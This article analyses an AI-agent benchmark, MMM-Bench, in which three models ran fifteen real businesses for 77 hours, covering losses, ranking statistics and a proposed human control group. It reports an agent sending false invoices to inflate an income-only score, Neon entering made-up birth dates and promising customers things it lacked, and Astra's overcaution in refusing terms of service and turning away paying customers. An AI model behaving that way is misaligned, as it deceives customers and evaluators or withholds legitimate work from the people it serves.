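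A person would probably also have struggled to find paying customers in three days. That difficulty does not excuse sending false invoices. If anyone had paid them, the agent would have scored higher on a test that measures only income.

### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

Andon Labs set stricter rules for Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) and published the results on December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each one. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the set-up. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agents could start other agents to help them. They had to come up with their own ideas and follow four rules:

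- no cold outreach (unsolicited messages to strangers)
- easy refunds
- delivery within 24 hours
- a product or service that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

The 15 businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours, and all of them lost money. The sales and losses below come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which lists each business separately, and the revenue comes from Faisal.

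| Model | Sales | Revenue | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $18 | $254 | $89 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $95 | $503 | $203 | $1,013 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $130 | $311 | $256 | $1,282 |
| All 15 businesses | 12 | $825.91 | $18 | $503 | $183 | $2,742 |

Fable found things people would pay for, but it spent too much on finding customers. Each spending figure here is the business's revenue plus its loss. Rescheck Desk, which sold energy-code reports that builders need for permits, spent $450 to make four sales averaging $79. Same Day Funeral Programs spent $841 to make two sales at $169. Fable's other five sales, four of them from a business called Santa Picked Up, brought in a total of $44.

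Astra was extremely cautious. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, asked for human help 21 times, and read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Neon did more on its own, including tasks the other models passed to a human. But it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it didn't have.

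These losses don't include the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs has not published. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 worth of computing in 72 hours, or $400 each. At that rate, the 15 businesses would have used about $6,000 worth, more than twice their combined losses.

### Why the winner sold nothing

MMM-Bench ranks models by average profit, and Astra came first. But a business that did nothing would have kept its full $1,000 and beaten all 15 businesses. In Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, a player that did nothing would go bankrupt from the daily fee.

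Astra reached this conclusion on its own, though 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) relays Andon Labs' comment that it came more from pessimism than from data. The conclusion was still right for anyone who sold as badly as these agents did. Astra didn't fully follow it and spent an average of $65 per business on advertising.

The order of the top two could easily be luck. Astra's average lead over Fable is $113, about 1.3 standard errors with five businesses each. Much of that lead comes from the funeral business; Fable's other four businesses lost an average of $128. Astra's lead over Neon is more reliable, at about three standard errors.

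The ranking also differs greatly from the simulated one. Fable 5.2 made nearly all the real sales but came only twelfth in Vending-Bench 2, which an earlier version of Astra had led. The simulation tests how well a model buys and restocks, but not whether it can get a stranger to visit a new website and pay.

A 77-hour deadline also favours caution. A new company usually pays for its website and first advertisements before it has regular customers, and few human businesses would show a profit by the fourth day. Andon Labs' founders thought even three months was too short for their store. When MMM-Bench ended, Fable had five working websites and some evidence about which advertisements led to sales. A real owner could have built on both, but neither added to the score.

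### The only human figure

No human founders took part in MMM-Bench. The only comparison with people is the conversion rate, the share of ad clicks that lead to a purchase. Faisal gives Fable's rate as 1.7%, compared with about 4% for typical campaigns run by people. All 12 sales came through Google's advertising service.

Eleven sales at a rate of 1.7% means about 650 clicks. With so few sales, Fable's true rate could be from about 0.9% to 3%, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap from the typical 4%. But the comparison may still be unfair, because the 4% presumably includes established firms with customer reviews and advertisements they have improved over months, whereas Fable's businesses were hours old. Many advertisers also count a phone call or a completed form as a conversion, which would raise the typical figure. A new business run by a person might well start below 4%.

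Even at a 4% conversion rate, Fable would not quite have made a profit. With the same clicks, prices and spending, its revenue would have risen from $698 to about $1,640, against costs of about $1,710. Assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil, it would have lost about $14 per business and finished first. To break even, it would have needed a rate of 4.2%, cheaper clicks or higher prices.

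This supports Andon Labs' view, as Faisal reports it, that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. It also suggests that an average human advertiser with Fable's products and budget would have lost money in those 77 hours.

### A control group of people

To compare agents with people, Andon Labs would need human founders to start businesses in the same week as the agents, with the same $1,000, tools and rules. It should recruit people who have sold things online before and report beginners separately. Some founders should work without AI and others with an agent's help. Many real owners can now use an agent, and one that loses to a person working alone might still make that person much more productive.

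Some obstacles in MMM-Bench had little to do with business skill. A person has a birth date to enter on a form and can accept a website's terms, while an agent has to ask for help, lie or give up. Andon Labs could remove this difference by opening every account in advance. The ban on cold outreach should also cover friends and relatives, because they are often a new owner's first customers and an agent has none.

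Working time is harder to equalise. An agent can work for all 77 hours, but a person might manage 40. At $25 an hour, those 40 hours would cost $1,000, so almost no human founder would make a profit after paying themselves. The fairest approach is to publish results before deducting wages and computing costs, to show who is better at business, and again after deducting them, to show who is cheaper to employ.

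Five businesses per group are too few to reliably detect a $100 difference in average profit. Within each model's group, losses varied by about $120 around the average. If human results varied as much, Andon Labs would need about 23 businesses per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Wages for 23 founders would come to about $23,000. If the results varied twice as much, which is likely once some businesses succeed, Andon Labs would need about 90 businesses per group.

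The test should also last several months, so early spending has time to pay off. Longer runs would make founders' wages the main expense, unless the founders worked part-time after the first week.

A smaller experiment could isolate selling skill. A person and a model would each write a web page for the same product at the same price, and the site would show each visitor one of the two at random. Both pages would have the same advertisements, lack of reviews and Christmas shoppers. About 820 visitors per page would be enough to detect a difference as large as 1.7% of visitors buying versus 4%. The experiment would cost less than $4,500 at the price Fable paid per click.
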